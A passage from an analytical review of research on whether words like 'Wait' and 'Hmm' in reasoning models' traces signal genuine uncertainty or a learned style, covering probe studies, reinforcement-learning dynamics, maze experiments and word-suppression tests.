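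A response counted as highly confident if the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 responses and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this standard. The table gives inflection points per 100 steps, where a step is one paragraph of the trace.

| Inflection point | R1, highly confident | R1, other | GPT-OSS, highly confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
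| Realization | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtrack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Highly confident responses contained about half as many inflection points, or second thoughts, per step as less confident ones. Two models from different companies showed this pattern, which is the best evidence here that second thoughts accompany uncertainty.

The abstract makes a much stronger claim, that inflection points occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts". Goodfire claims only that confident responses contain half as many, and adds that single inflection points don't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. The paper's numbers support the weaker wording. R1's overall rate was 3.8 inflection points per 100 steps, which implies that responses outside the highly confident group contained roughly 85% of the inflection points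 but also roughly 72% of the steps.

The abstract also describes a different comparison from the one in the table. The table compares steadily confident responses with all the rest, many of which may contain no large shift. For example, a response would count as "other" if the probe started at 85% and rose gently to 99%. The abstract seems to combine this comparison with a separate analysis of shifts, which had mixed results. The body of the paper says that such steps reflect genuine updates "typically (but not universally)". The body of the paper and the project page agree about the data, but the abstract overstates it.

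### What happens just before the word

For the separate analysis, Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading option changed by 20% from one step to the next, then looked for inflection points within ten steps. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU-Redux, but there was no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS wrote a reconsideration after 59% of shifts and in 35% of stretches without one on MMLU-Redux, but the relation reversed on GPQA-Diamond.

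In some settings, GPT-OSS's inflection points came before the shifts instead. Boppana and colleagues suggest that in these cases writing the doubt may drive the internal change, as the instrumental view would predict. But the results changed substantially with the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count, so they are at best weak evidence for either view.

In a single case, the text can change at the same time as the probe's prediction. On a question about what a piece of Python 3 code would print, the probe favoured option B, which fits Python 2, and reached 90% after R1 had considered each option. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to option C.

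Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, looked at many more moments in a smaller model. They split the traces that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 produced on GSM8K questions into paragraphs, and used phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" to identify reflections. The average entropy per token was 0.734 in paragraphs just before a reflection and 0.599 in those just before other paragraphs. With 50,456 pairs of paragraphs, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

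The difference in entropy between paragraphs just before a reflection and other paragraphs is small compared with the variation among paragraphs. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, a random paragraph from just before a reflection has higher entropy than a random paragraph from elsewhere about 61% of the time. Entropy can also rise when the same point could be phrased many ways, even if there is no uncertainty about the answer. Question difficulty may account for part of the difference.

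Yan and colleagues also computed a "reflection direction", the average difference between activations at the start of reflecting paragraphs and at the start of other paragraphs. They used the model's position along this direction at the end of the trace to predict whether its answer was right. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before, this scored 0.85 for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one, but only 0.56 for QwQ-32B. They take this as evidence that uncertainty triggers reflection. But by the end of a trace, the model has processed every "Wait" it wrote, so its position may partly depend on how often it has reflected.

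A closer look at the activations before the word comes from Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They compared the same 8-billion-parameter model with its base model, using a tool called a crosscoder, which breaks activations down into features that are mostly inactive at any one time. For a trace $x$ that stops just before "wait", let $M(x)$ be the total probability of the word in its various spellings. The contribution of feature $f_j$ is the amount by which this probability falls when the feature is set to zero:

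$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j \leftarrow 0)$$

Troitskii and colleagues estimated how much each of 32,768 features affected the probability of "wait", then examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. They chose these features for their effect on the word, so the test for the indicator view is whether the features also respond to anything else.

Features that raised the probability of "wait" were mostly active where the model backtracked. Those that lowered it were more varied. Some were active at the end of the reasoning or at a final answer, some where the model returned to an earlier step, and some where it expressed uncertainty. The last group is a problem for the view that "wait" simply reports doubt, because a feature linked to doubt should make the word more likely. One explanation is that the model can express doubt in several ways, and when it is about to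 write "I don't know" it is less likely to write "wait".

Troitskii and colleagues added the features to the model's activations while it looked for three primes that sum to 100. Several features made the model conclude its reasoning when added in one direction and extend it when added in the opposite direction. This shows that the model's state before "wait" affects how the reasoning continues, but this experiment used only one prompt. On 100 MATH problems, three features that suppress "wait" left accuracy close to the original 81%, and one that promotes it cut accuracy to 61%.

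The word "wait" can also follow very different states. Hwang and colleagues sorted its occurrences by whether they came before or after the probability of the correct answer jumps. Before the jump, the model was typically still exploring, as in "Wait, but in this case". Afterwards, it had usually found the answer and was checking it, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". A reader who sees only the word can't tell which state the model is in.

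### Right about the response and wrong about the moment

A student might frown twice as often in hard exams as in easy ones, but at random times during each. An invigilator could count the frowns to tell which exam the student was probably sitting, but couldn't tell from any single frown which question was causing trouble.

R1's second thoughts, or inflection points, on MMLU-Redux give a reader much the same kind of information. They are 2.25 times as frequent in the less confident responses as in the highly confident ones. The odds that a randomly chosen step comes from a less confident response are about 2.6 to 1. If the step contains an inflection point, the odds rise to about 5.8 to 1. An inflection point is therefore evidence that the response is a less confident one, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence changed at that step.

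Hwang and colleagues found a similar relation between the words and the confidence that models report when asked. They took the probability of words associated with right answers, such as "Therefore", and subtracted the probability of words associated with wrong ones, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The difference correlated with reported confidence at 0.80 to 0.99 in four models. In two of them the rank correlation was exactly 1, which suggests that the calculation used averages for a few broad bands of confidence instead of individual traces. Such averages can correlate strongly even if the words in any one trace are a poor guide to the model's confidence.

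A defender of the indicator view could reply that the tests of timing are too strict. The word may come several steps after the change it reports, and if that delay varies, the link is harder to detect. The probe may also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. A model can have low confidence in a multiplication and still have high confidence that the answer is B. In that case "Wait" is an accurate report, even though the probe's output wouldn't be expected to change.

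The probe's training makes this worse. Boppana and colleagues trained it to predict the final answer from any point in the trace, so a perfect probe would predict that answer from the beginning. If the model favoured B for thirty steps and then switched to C, it would show C throughout and miss the switch. The real probe isn't perfect and did follow the change in the Python example, but its steadiness elsewhere is weaker evidence against the words than it appears.

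Another explanation is less favourable to the indicator view. A model may have learned that traces on hard questions contain many second thoughts, and write in that style throughout whenever a question looks hard. Inflection points would then be more common in uncertain responses but unrelated to the moments when confidence changes. Readers could learn from them about the question, which they can already see, but hardly anything about how this attempt at it was going.

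Running the same question many times could separate these explanations. If "Wait" reports the state of a particular attempt, it should appear more often in the runs where the probe is less confident. The comparison in *Reasoning Theater* adjusts for the number of steps but not for the question. If the relation between "Wait" and the probe's confidence disappeared among runs of the same question, the words would be a style that models adopt for hard problems, as the incidental view holds.

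## The view that the words are a learned style

On the incidental view, a reasoning model's "Wait" is a habit that came from human text or other models' traces and survived because training rewards only right answers. It is like the "So" of a lecturer who begins every answer with that word but probably isn't drawing a conclusion each time. Someone who holds this view can accept that checking a sum is useful and still think the remark that introduces the check has no effect.

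Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that we should expect human-sounding traces from models that learn from so much human writing. They suggest that the models may be imitating "cultural routines", an idea they take from Alison Gopnik's work on child development. If so, a "hmm" in a trace would be evidence only that people write "hmm" in such places.

### Where the words come from

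If models learned these words during reinforcement learning because the words helped, models without that training should lack them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested this on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero. As a base model, it has mainly learned to continue text. The researchers gave it 500 problems from MATH and counted a response as reflective only if a search for listed phrases and a GPT-4o-mini judge both identified it as such. The base model produced what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In one response, it wrote "Aha! I can use this" before expanding a sine. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote the stage direction "awkward silence", then "Wait, I'm overthinking", and then a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows.

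An awkward silence doesn't help with counting entries, and the phrase must come from scripts, chat logs or similar text. Model families also use different words for reflection. Llama models often write "think again", while Qwen2.5 models favour phrases such as "re-evaluate", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. The researchers attribute this to different pretraining data, as would be expected of a habit learned from text.

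Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 began using "wait" regularly during mid-training, a stage after pretraining in which the data included reasoning traces. The model wrote the word at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. They also looked at 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. None of the base models used the word, but 13 of the fine-tuned models did. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

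Reinforcement learning alone almost never led models to write "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that did not use the word. Their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. No similar opener, such as "hmm" or "hold on", replaced it. In the remaining model, built on Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate rose to 0.29, mostly in sentences where the model corrected itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in that base model.

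The clearest evidence comes from two descendants of Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained on R1's traces, writes "wait" 3.25 times per thousand tokens and scores 89.5% on MATH-500. The other, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, was trained by reinforcement learning alone. It wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens and scores 91.4%. A model can therefore become very good at these problems without the word. But most of the set is easy for both models, and under the instrumental view, markers should help mainly on hard problems. A model that has learned to start its checks with "wait" may also depend on the word, even though another model doesn't need it.

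### How reward reaches a word

In the group-relative training that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, every token of a trace receives the advantage of the whole trace. Suppose the model writes four traces for one question, two right ones that score 1 and two wrong ones that score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right trace has an advantage of +1 and each wrong trace has an advantage of −1. "Hmm" appears once in each right trace and once in one of the wrong ones.

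| Trace | Score | Advantage | Contains "Hmm" | Push on "Hmm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | yes | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | no | 0 |

The net push is +1, so the model becomes slightly more likely to write "Hmm". This would happen whether the word had led to the right answers or had done nothing.

Over many questions, accidents like this one mostly average out. If "Hmm" has an even chance of appearing in each trace, whether right or wrong, the net push from a group of two right and two wrong traces averages zero and has a typical size of 1. After 10,000 such groups, the accidental pushes add up to about 100 in either direction, because random steps grow with the square root of their number. If writing "Hmm" helps a little, so that it appears in 52.5% of right traces and 50% of wrong ones, the average push is only 0.05 per group, but it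 adds up to 500 after 10,000 groups. A small real effect therefore outweighs the accidents in a long run of training but may not in a short one.

Training doesn't make a word more likely in the long run merely because the word appears where things are going well. Suppose a model writes "Hmm" mostly when its working is sound. Correct traces will then contain "Hmm" more often, and training on them will raise its probability. But at the same points, some traces contain "So" instead and succeed just as often, so training raises the probability of "So" too. Since the two words compete for the same probability, these effects cancel out.

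If a word doesn't affect what follows, reward gives training no lasting reason to remove it. Some training methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, which helps preserve habits it already had. This supports the incidental view's explanation of why the words persist, but reward also gives training no lasting reason to make such words more common.

Length complicates this, because a word can affect how long a trace is without affecting whether it is right. The original training rule divides each trace's advantage by its length, so every token in trace $i$ receives

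$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and $|o_i|$ the number of tokens. Consider a trace that has already gone wrong beyond repair. If "So" ends it at 500 tokens, each token receives −1/500. If "Hmm" leads to another 500 tokens of fruitless checking, each receives only −1/1,000. Training then favours "Hmm" at that point, although it repaired nothing. In a trace that is going to be right, the same rule favours the shorter ending.

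*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this bias and tested a corrected rule on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the original rule, responses kept getting longer even as reward improved more slowly. The corrected rule prevented this and made wrong responses much shorter. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly argue that spreading the final reward evenly over all tokens encourages long traces, which people mistake for better reasoning.

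The bias could also produce words that look like reports of doubt. Using probes, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models carry some information about whether their current answer is right. A model could use that information to write "Hmm" and continue when it is failing, and to stop when it is succeeding. A reader could then learn something about the model's state from the word, even though it had become common for a reason unrelated to fixing mistakes.

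The same paper also tested whether the finished R1-Zero was more accurate when it reflected. The researchers took the questions that had drawn at least one reflective response in eight attempts, sampled 100 more responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, which most studies of these words don't do, but it doesn't control for differences between attempts. If R1-Zero reflects more when a first attempt has gone badly, equal accuracy could mean that reflection fixed enough errors to make up for the worse start. The researchers also acknowledge that reflection may have helped the model explore during training.

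### Whether training leaves the words alone

Kou and colleagues tested what reinforcement learning does to a purely stylistic habit. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of group-relative reinforcement learning, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" did not appear once in about three million tokens.

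Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, so training might have removed "wait" only because that shortened the responses. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a much higher limit, and the word still almost disappeared. In a parallel run that used the more neutral opener "Next" instead, the model kept using "Next" about 12% as often as before. "Wait" itself evidently hurt this model's performance, perhaps by setting off checks that a small model couldn't carry out well.

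Training can therefore remove a marker quickly, which weakens the incidental view's explanation of why the words survive elsewhere. OLMo-3, which had learned "wait" from full reasoning traces, still used the word at 81% of its original rate after Kou and colleagues ran 400 steps of group-relative training on it. If a purely stylistic word can disappear in 400 steps, the survival of "wait" in OLMo-3 suggests that it wasn't only a matter of style there. The comparison is loose, because the two models differ in size and OLMo-3 saw the word in far more than 512 examples.

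The recipe that OLMo-3's developers used had the opposite effect. The rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per thousand tokens to a peak of 17.0 during the run and ended at 12.4. A word that does no work should spread like this only by accident or through some side effect such as length. Accident is hard to rule out, because each recipe has been tracked through only one full run of this model. The share of occurrences followed by a comma also fell, from 88.9% to 37.5%. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" nearly doubled as a share of all uses, and the sentences that began with "wait" shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1.

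Kou and colleagues compare this to the way common words in human languages wear down with use. Their test with inserted errors found that "wait" became better at separating flawed solutions from correct ones, although they had predicted that it would lose meaning, as worn words usually do. A word's frequency therefore doesn't show whether a habit became useful during training or a useful word became a habit.

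### Knowing how and learning when

People learn the word "stop" from other people, and it still makes them stop. Similarly, a model could pick up "Wait" from human text and then learn to write it where a check is likely to help. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* offers evidence for a broader version of this reply to the incidental view.

The researchers first sorted the sentences in reasoning traces without choosing categories beforehand. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each average as a mixture of a few recurring features. They gave each version only 5 to 15 features so that each feature would capture a broad type of sentence. A language model then read examples of each type and named it. The types include arithmetic, checking a result and signals of re-evaluation. For one 7-billion-parameter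 model, 14 of the 15 types matched a label that a person had written.

Next they built a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. The base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes it. When both predict the same next token, the base model continues. When their predictions differ, the researchers use the reasoning model's activations to choose a type of sentence and steer the base model towards it. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been capable of the behaviours and mainly lacked the ability to choose when to use them.

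For models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B 97.2%, with steering applied to under 12% of tokens. In two of the models, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two test sets, but steering towards a random category closed only 20% to 28%. Steering in random directions made the base model worse.

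The hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which it uses at every token, but the result is still good evidence that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models when to use abilities they already have. So finding reflection in a base model doesn't show that reflection is useless after training.

The result is much weaker as a defence of the words themselves. The models with the high recovery all belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, whose 32-billion-parameter member hardly ever writes "wait", so these models evidently learned to time something other than that marker. The hybrid closed only about 8% of the gap on average in the models distilled from R1, which do write "wait" often. The paper's figure of 11% matches the average when QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, is included. The researchers conclude that distillation teaches new behaviours instead of new timing, though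 they accept that their method may have failed to find the right directions.

### Traces without their meaning

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should not assume a trace means the same thing to the model as it does to them. Their main example is "aha", which a person may say because something has just changed in their mind. They write that a model has no such internal state, and that its next step differs from the last only by one more token in the context.

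This conclusion is hasty, because a model's activations differ from one token to the next. What they encode can change sharply within a trace, as when R1's favoured answer switched from B to C on the Python question. An "aha" could mark such a change, though Kambhampati and colleagues are right that the word alone is no evidence of one.

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, the symbols that the model writes and reads back, from reasoning text, which is what a person understands by the same symbols in English. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and how they do so could have little to do with their English meaning. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace.

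Kambhampati and colleagues propose, as a speculation, that a trace is a learned addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, training finds extra text $PA$ such that

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

and nothing in this requires $PA$ to make sense to anyone. If so, "Hmm" could raise the chance of a right answer without expressing hesitation. The proposal is therefore compatible with the words having effects, and counts more against reading them as reports than against their doing work. Kambhampati and colleagues say explicitly that their objection doesn't extend to research on how traces help the model itself.

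Their experimental support comes from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first and can log every square it considers. A program can check such a log line by line, which nobody can do for R1's English. One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its correct log and path. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but each log came from a different maze.

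On mazes of the type used in training, the model trained on correct logs found a valid path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on swapped logs and 10.0% for a model trained on paths alone. On a second type of maze, which could contain loops, a model trained on swapped logs found a valid path 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for one trained on correct logs. The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a log that was valid for the maze they were solving, so the content of the logs can't be what helped.

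Reinforcement learning on final answers didn't make the logs more truthful either. On mazes with loops, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The incidental view would predict this for any text that the reward doesn't check.

Another result is evidence against this view. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on correct and swapped logs in different proportions. Accuracy was high when the logs were all correct or all swapped, but lower when they were mixed. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning, but a model that ignored the content of correct logs should have lost little accuracy when some of them were swapped. The drop suggests that models use the content when it is reliable and learn another method when it never is.

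A maze-solving model with about 380 million parameters may be a poor guide to large language models, because it was not trained on ordinary English and has one narrow task. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. In a question-answering study by Kambhampati and colleagues, pretrained Llama and Qwen models did better after learning from wrong intermediate steps than from correct ones. These results make size a less serious objection, although they still come from fine-tuning on particular tasks.

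A second problem is that the search logs list only squares and costs, with no self-commentary such as "Wait". The Countdown experiment by Gandhi and colleagues came closer to testing whether such comments matter. As in the maze experiments, the training examples didn't need to be correct, but the results also suggest that a pattern of checking can matter, which the maze logs couldn't test.

The swapped logs also show only what a model can learn to work without. R1 and its descendants learned from traces whose content was usually relevant to the problem, and they may have come to rely on that content. To find out whether they also rely on "Wait", researchers have to change the traces that the trained models produce.

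## What happens when the words are removed

The most direct way to find out whether a trained model relies on "Wait" is to stop it from writing the word and count its wrong answers. Researchers call this suppression. Several strong models score almost as well on mathematics when they can't write "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words, but smaller models that learned to reason by copying traces score much worse on hard problems. Neither result shows whether the remarks matter, because a model that can't write "Wait" can often begin the same check with another word.

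### How to block a word

In token suppression, researchers intervene while the model writes. At step $t$ the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_t(v)$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If $B_t$ is the set of tokens that would complete a banned word at that step, the altered scores and probabilities are

$$\tilde z_t(v) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } v \in B_t \\ z_t(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde p_t(v) = \frac{e^{\tilde z_t(v)}}{\sum_u e^{\tilde z_t(u)}}$$

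A token with a score of minus infinity has a probability of zero, and the other tokens' probabilities rise in proportion to their original values.

Suppose a model is about to start a sentence with "So" (50%), "Wait" (30%), "But" (15%) or "Therefore" (5%). With "Wait" banned, the chances become 71% for "So", 21% for "But" and 7% for "Therefore". Suppose also that a check follows "Wait" 80% of the time and "But" 70% of the time, and never follows the other two. The ban then lowers the chance of a check at this point from about 35% to 15%. Banning "But" as well would reduce it to zero, so the choice of keywords matters as much for a ban as for a count.

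Long words take more care to block because a model writes them in pieces, called tokens. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of "Alternatively" split into three tokens, numbered 201, 305 and 412. Its method blocks token 412 only when 201 and 305 come immediately before it. The model can still use each token elsewhere, but it may write the first two and then have to finish the word another way.

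Banning "wait" changes the word's score but not the activations that produce the score. The features that Troitskii and colleagues found to promote "wait" therefore stay active, and they can make the model more likely to begin the same step with different words.

### Shorter traces and uneven losses

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, tested token suppression on the widest range of models, under the name NoWait. They compiled a list of 17 frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as more ordinary words such as "but", "however", "now", "other" and "any". They then banned every token that contained one of these words, except for obvious accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

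They applied the ban to five series of models on ten benchmarks covering text, images and video. They report in their abstract that the ban shortened traces by "up to 27%–51%" with no loss of usefulness. The individual reductions range more widely, from 13% for Qwen3-32B on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition to 60% for Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, on EMMA-mini.

The table gives accuracy on three mathematics competitions with and without the ban. Wang and colleagues classify the first three models as trained with reinforcement learning and the rest as distilled, meaning trained on another model's output.

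| Model | Type | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Reinforcement learning | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 |
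| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Distilled | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 |

Each AIME has only 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues ran each test five times, so a change of two or three points means little. For the first three models, the six AIME scores rose by 0.3 points on average. For the distilled models, all ten AIME scores fell, by 9.6 points on average, while scores on the easier AMC barely changed. The instrumental view predicts this loss on harder problems for models that depend on the words.

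Wang and colleagues argue that the difference comes from how the models learned. A model that copied the structure of long traces needs the words that hold the structure together, and fails to check its work without them. But imitation can't be enough to create this dependence, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus also learned from traces before its reinforcement learning, and the ban did not lower its overall score on AIME. Reinforcement learning may have taught it other ways to start a check, even though Kou and colleagues found that this training also raised its use of "wait" from 1.56 to 2.58 times per thousand tokens.

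The largest losses in the table should also be read with caution. Without the ban, all three smaller Qwen3 models scored higher than Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, which is surprising. Under the ban, the 14-billion-parameter model was only three points behind Qwen3-32B. Much of the difference between their losses therefore comes from the scores without the ban, some of which luck may have raised or lowered. The losses of the other two distilled models don't have this problem.

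Difficulty may matter because of the two uses of "wait" that Hwang and colleagues distinguished. On an easy problem, a model soon has the answer, so a ban should mostly remove the "wait" that comes after it, and save tokens. On a hard problem, more of the words removed would be those that prompt the model to look for another approach.

Outside mathematics, the ban did more harm than the abstract suggests. On the graduate science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 49.1% to 40.9%. Qwen3-4B's reported rise from 53.5% to 76.3% is probably an error, since it would put the model well above the 32-billion-parameter one. The two models that work with images lost accuracy in all eight visual comparisons, usually by about two points. The largest drop was Kimi-VL's on EMMA-mini, from 34.8% to 27.5%.

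Even so, skipping the reasoning lowers accuracy much more than banning the words. Wang and colleagues also tried a method called NoThink, which starts the model's answer with a ready-made statement that it has finished thinking. QwQ-32B then scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.3% under the word ban. NoThink had a smaller token limit, but QwQ used only about 8,000 of its 10,000 tokens on average.

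A model can still express the meaning of a banned word by using another language. In one printed trace, QvQ-72B-Preview had to say how the energy of a pendulum in a video changed after a woman added an object, ignoring friction. The trace was otherwise in English, but the model wrote the Chinese for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros" for "other". The ban had blocked all three English words.

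The same trace lost all its physics as well as its hesitation. Without the ban, QvQ compared the answer options and cited conservation of energy twice before choosing "keep same". With the ban, it described the video, called it well structured and gave the same answer. Wang and colleagues present the shorter trace as more direct reasoning, but it reads more like a description followed by a guess, which would fit the lower scores on visual tests.

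### A short limit on length

Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on two models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared token suppression with prompt suppression, which means instructing the model to use formal, objective language and giving it a list of words to avoid.

Their list has 31 different words, including "Wait", "Hmm", "Oops" and "Good", but also "I", "we", "Let", "Assume", "Consider" and "Using". Banning "Let" and "Assume" interferes with ordinary mathematics, since the model can no longer begin "Let $x$ be the number of apples". The model can still use "but", "however" and "check", which NoWait banned. Only six words are on both lists.

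Yu and colleagues report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Each cell below gives pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and then pass@16, the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a 10% chance in one attempt becomes 81% in 16. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro consists of academic questions with up to ten options.

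| Model | Suppression | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 28.0 / 64.5 | 7.7 / 37.8 | 15.1 / 35.3 | 78.6 / 95.9 |
| 1.5B | Prompt | 33.1 / 81.3 | 9.4 / 43.4 | 6.7 / 40.0 | 78.2 / 96.0 |
| 1.5B | Token | 28.5 / 64.2 | 8.9 / 38.8 | 10.1 / 36.3 | 75.6 / 95.1 |
| 7B | None | 63.7 / 90.9 | 38.7 / 70.1 | 21.6 / 48.1 | 91.2 / 97.3 |
| 7B | Prompt | 61.6 / 91.1 | 32.7 / 70.2 | 23.3 / 46.7 | 87.7 / 98.0 |
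| 7B | Token | 66.0 / 91.5 | 41.5 / 72.0 | 23.4 / 58.8 | 89.5 / 98.3 |

Token suppression raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on three of the four benchmarks and its pass@16 on AIME by more than ten points, but it lowered the smaller model's pass@1 on AIME by a third. Yu and colleagues fairly conclude that the words are "not uniformly necessary". They also argue that the larger gains at pass@16 show that correct lines of reasoning become easier to reach without the words, but this claim is much less secure, for a reason that has little to do with how the models reason.

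They limited every response to 4,096 tokens. In the NoWait experiment, which allowed 32,768, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on AIME 2024 averaged 7,755 tokens, so the lower limit probably cut off many traces before they reached an answer. A ban that shortens traces lets more of them finish, which can raise the score even if the ban makes the reasoning worse. Suppose that half the traces finish without the ban and 80% of those are right, for a score of 40%. If 65% finish with the ban but only 70% of those are right, the score rises to 45.5%.

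Several results suggest that this happened. Without suppression, the smaller model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so many of its responses evidently contained no usable answer. On GSM8K, by contrast, the larger model got 91.2% right, so at least that share of its traces must have finished. The ban lowered both models' pass@1 on GSM8K.

The comparison with NoWait is even more informative, because both experiments tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. Banning the words raised the model's score from 21.6% to 23.4% under a limit of 4,096 tokens, but lowered it from 34.7% to 26.7% under a limit of 32,768. The difference in limits is the most likely explanation of why a ban seemed to help in one experiment and hurt in the other, though this comparison doesn't prove it, because the experiments used different word lists and the test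 has only 30 problems.

Chance and guessing make the other figures harder to interpret. Under prompt suppression, the smaller model's AIME score rose from 6.7% at pass@1 to 23.3% at pass@2. Two attempts can't, on average, solve more than twice as many problems as one, so chance must have distorted at least one of these figures. On BIG-Bench Hard, most questions have a short list of possible answers. Random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. A rise in pass@16 from 64.5% to 81.3% may therefore mean only that more responses reached an answer and that the answers varied more.

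To test whether banning any words would have had the same effect, Yu and colleagues repeated the tests with a set of ordinary words, such as "near", "large" and "second", and with words about as frequent in the responses as the markers. When the prompt told the smaller model to avoid the markers, its pass@1 on BIG-Bench Hard was 33.1%, compared with 32.4% for the ordinary words, 32.2% for the frequency-matched words and 28.0% with no instruction. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the model to avoid some set of words, whichever words were listed.

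The controls better support an effect specific to the markers in the larger model under token suppression. On MMLU-Pro, banning the markers raised its score from 38.7% to 41.5%, while banning the two control lists produced 39.0% and 39.4%. But the frequency-matched lists include words like "that", "which" and "this", and losing those may itself hurt a model. The controls also don't match the markers in how much banning them shortens a trace, which was the most important difference to rule out given the limit of 4,096 tokens.

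### The check without the word

Yu and colleagues then looked at whether the models still checked their work. They used GPT-5.4-mini to sort the responses by whether they included checks or revisions of the reasoning before the answer, after it, both or neither. On GSM8K, almost none of the larger model's reflective responses moved into the "neither" group under token suppression, but many did under prompt suppression.

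In one GSM8K example, token suppression kept the model from writing "Wait", but it still checked its work. It wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350. That remark about its own difficulty is also self-commentary, which was still possible because the list of suppressed tokens included "I" but not "my".

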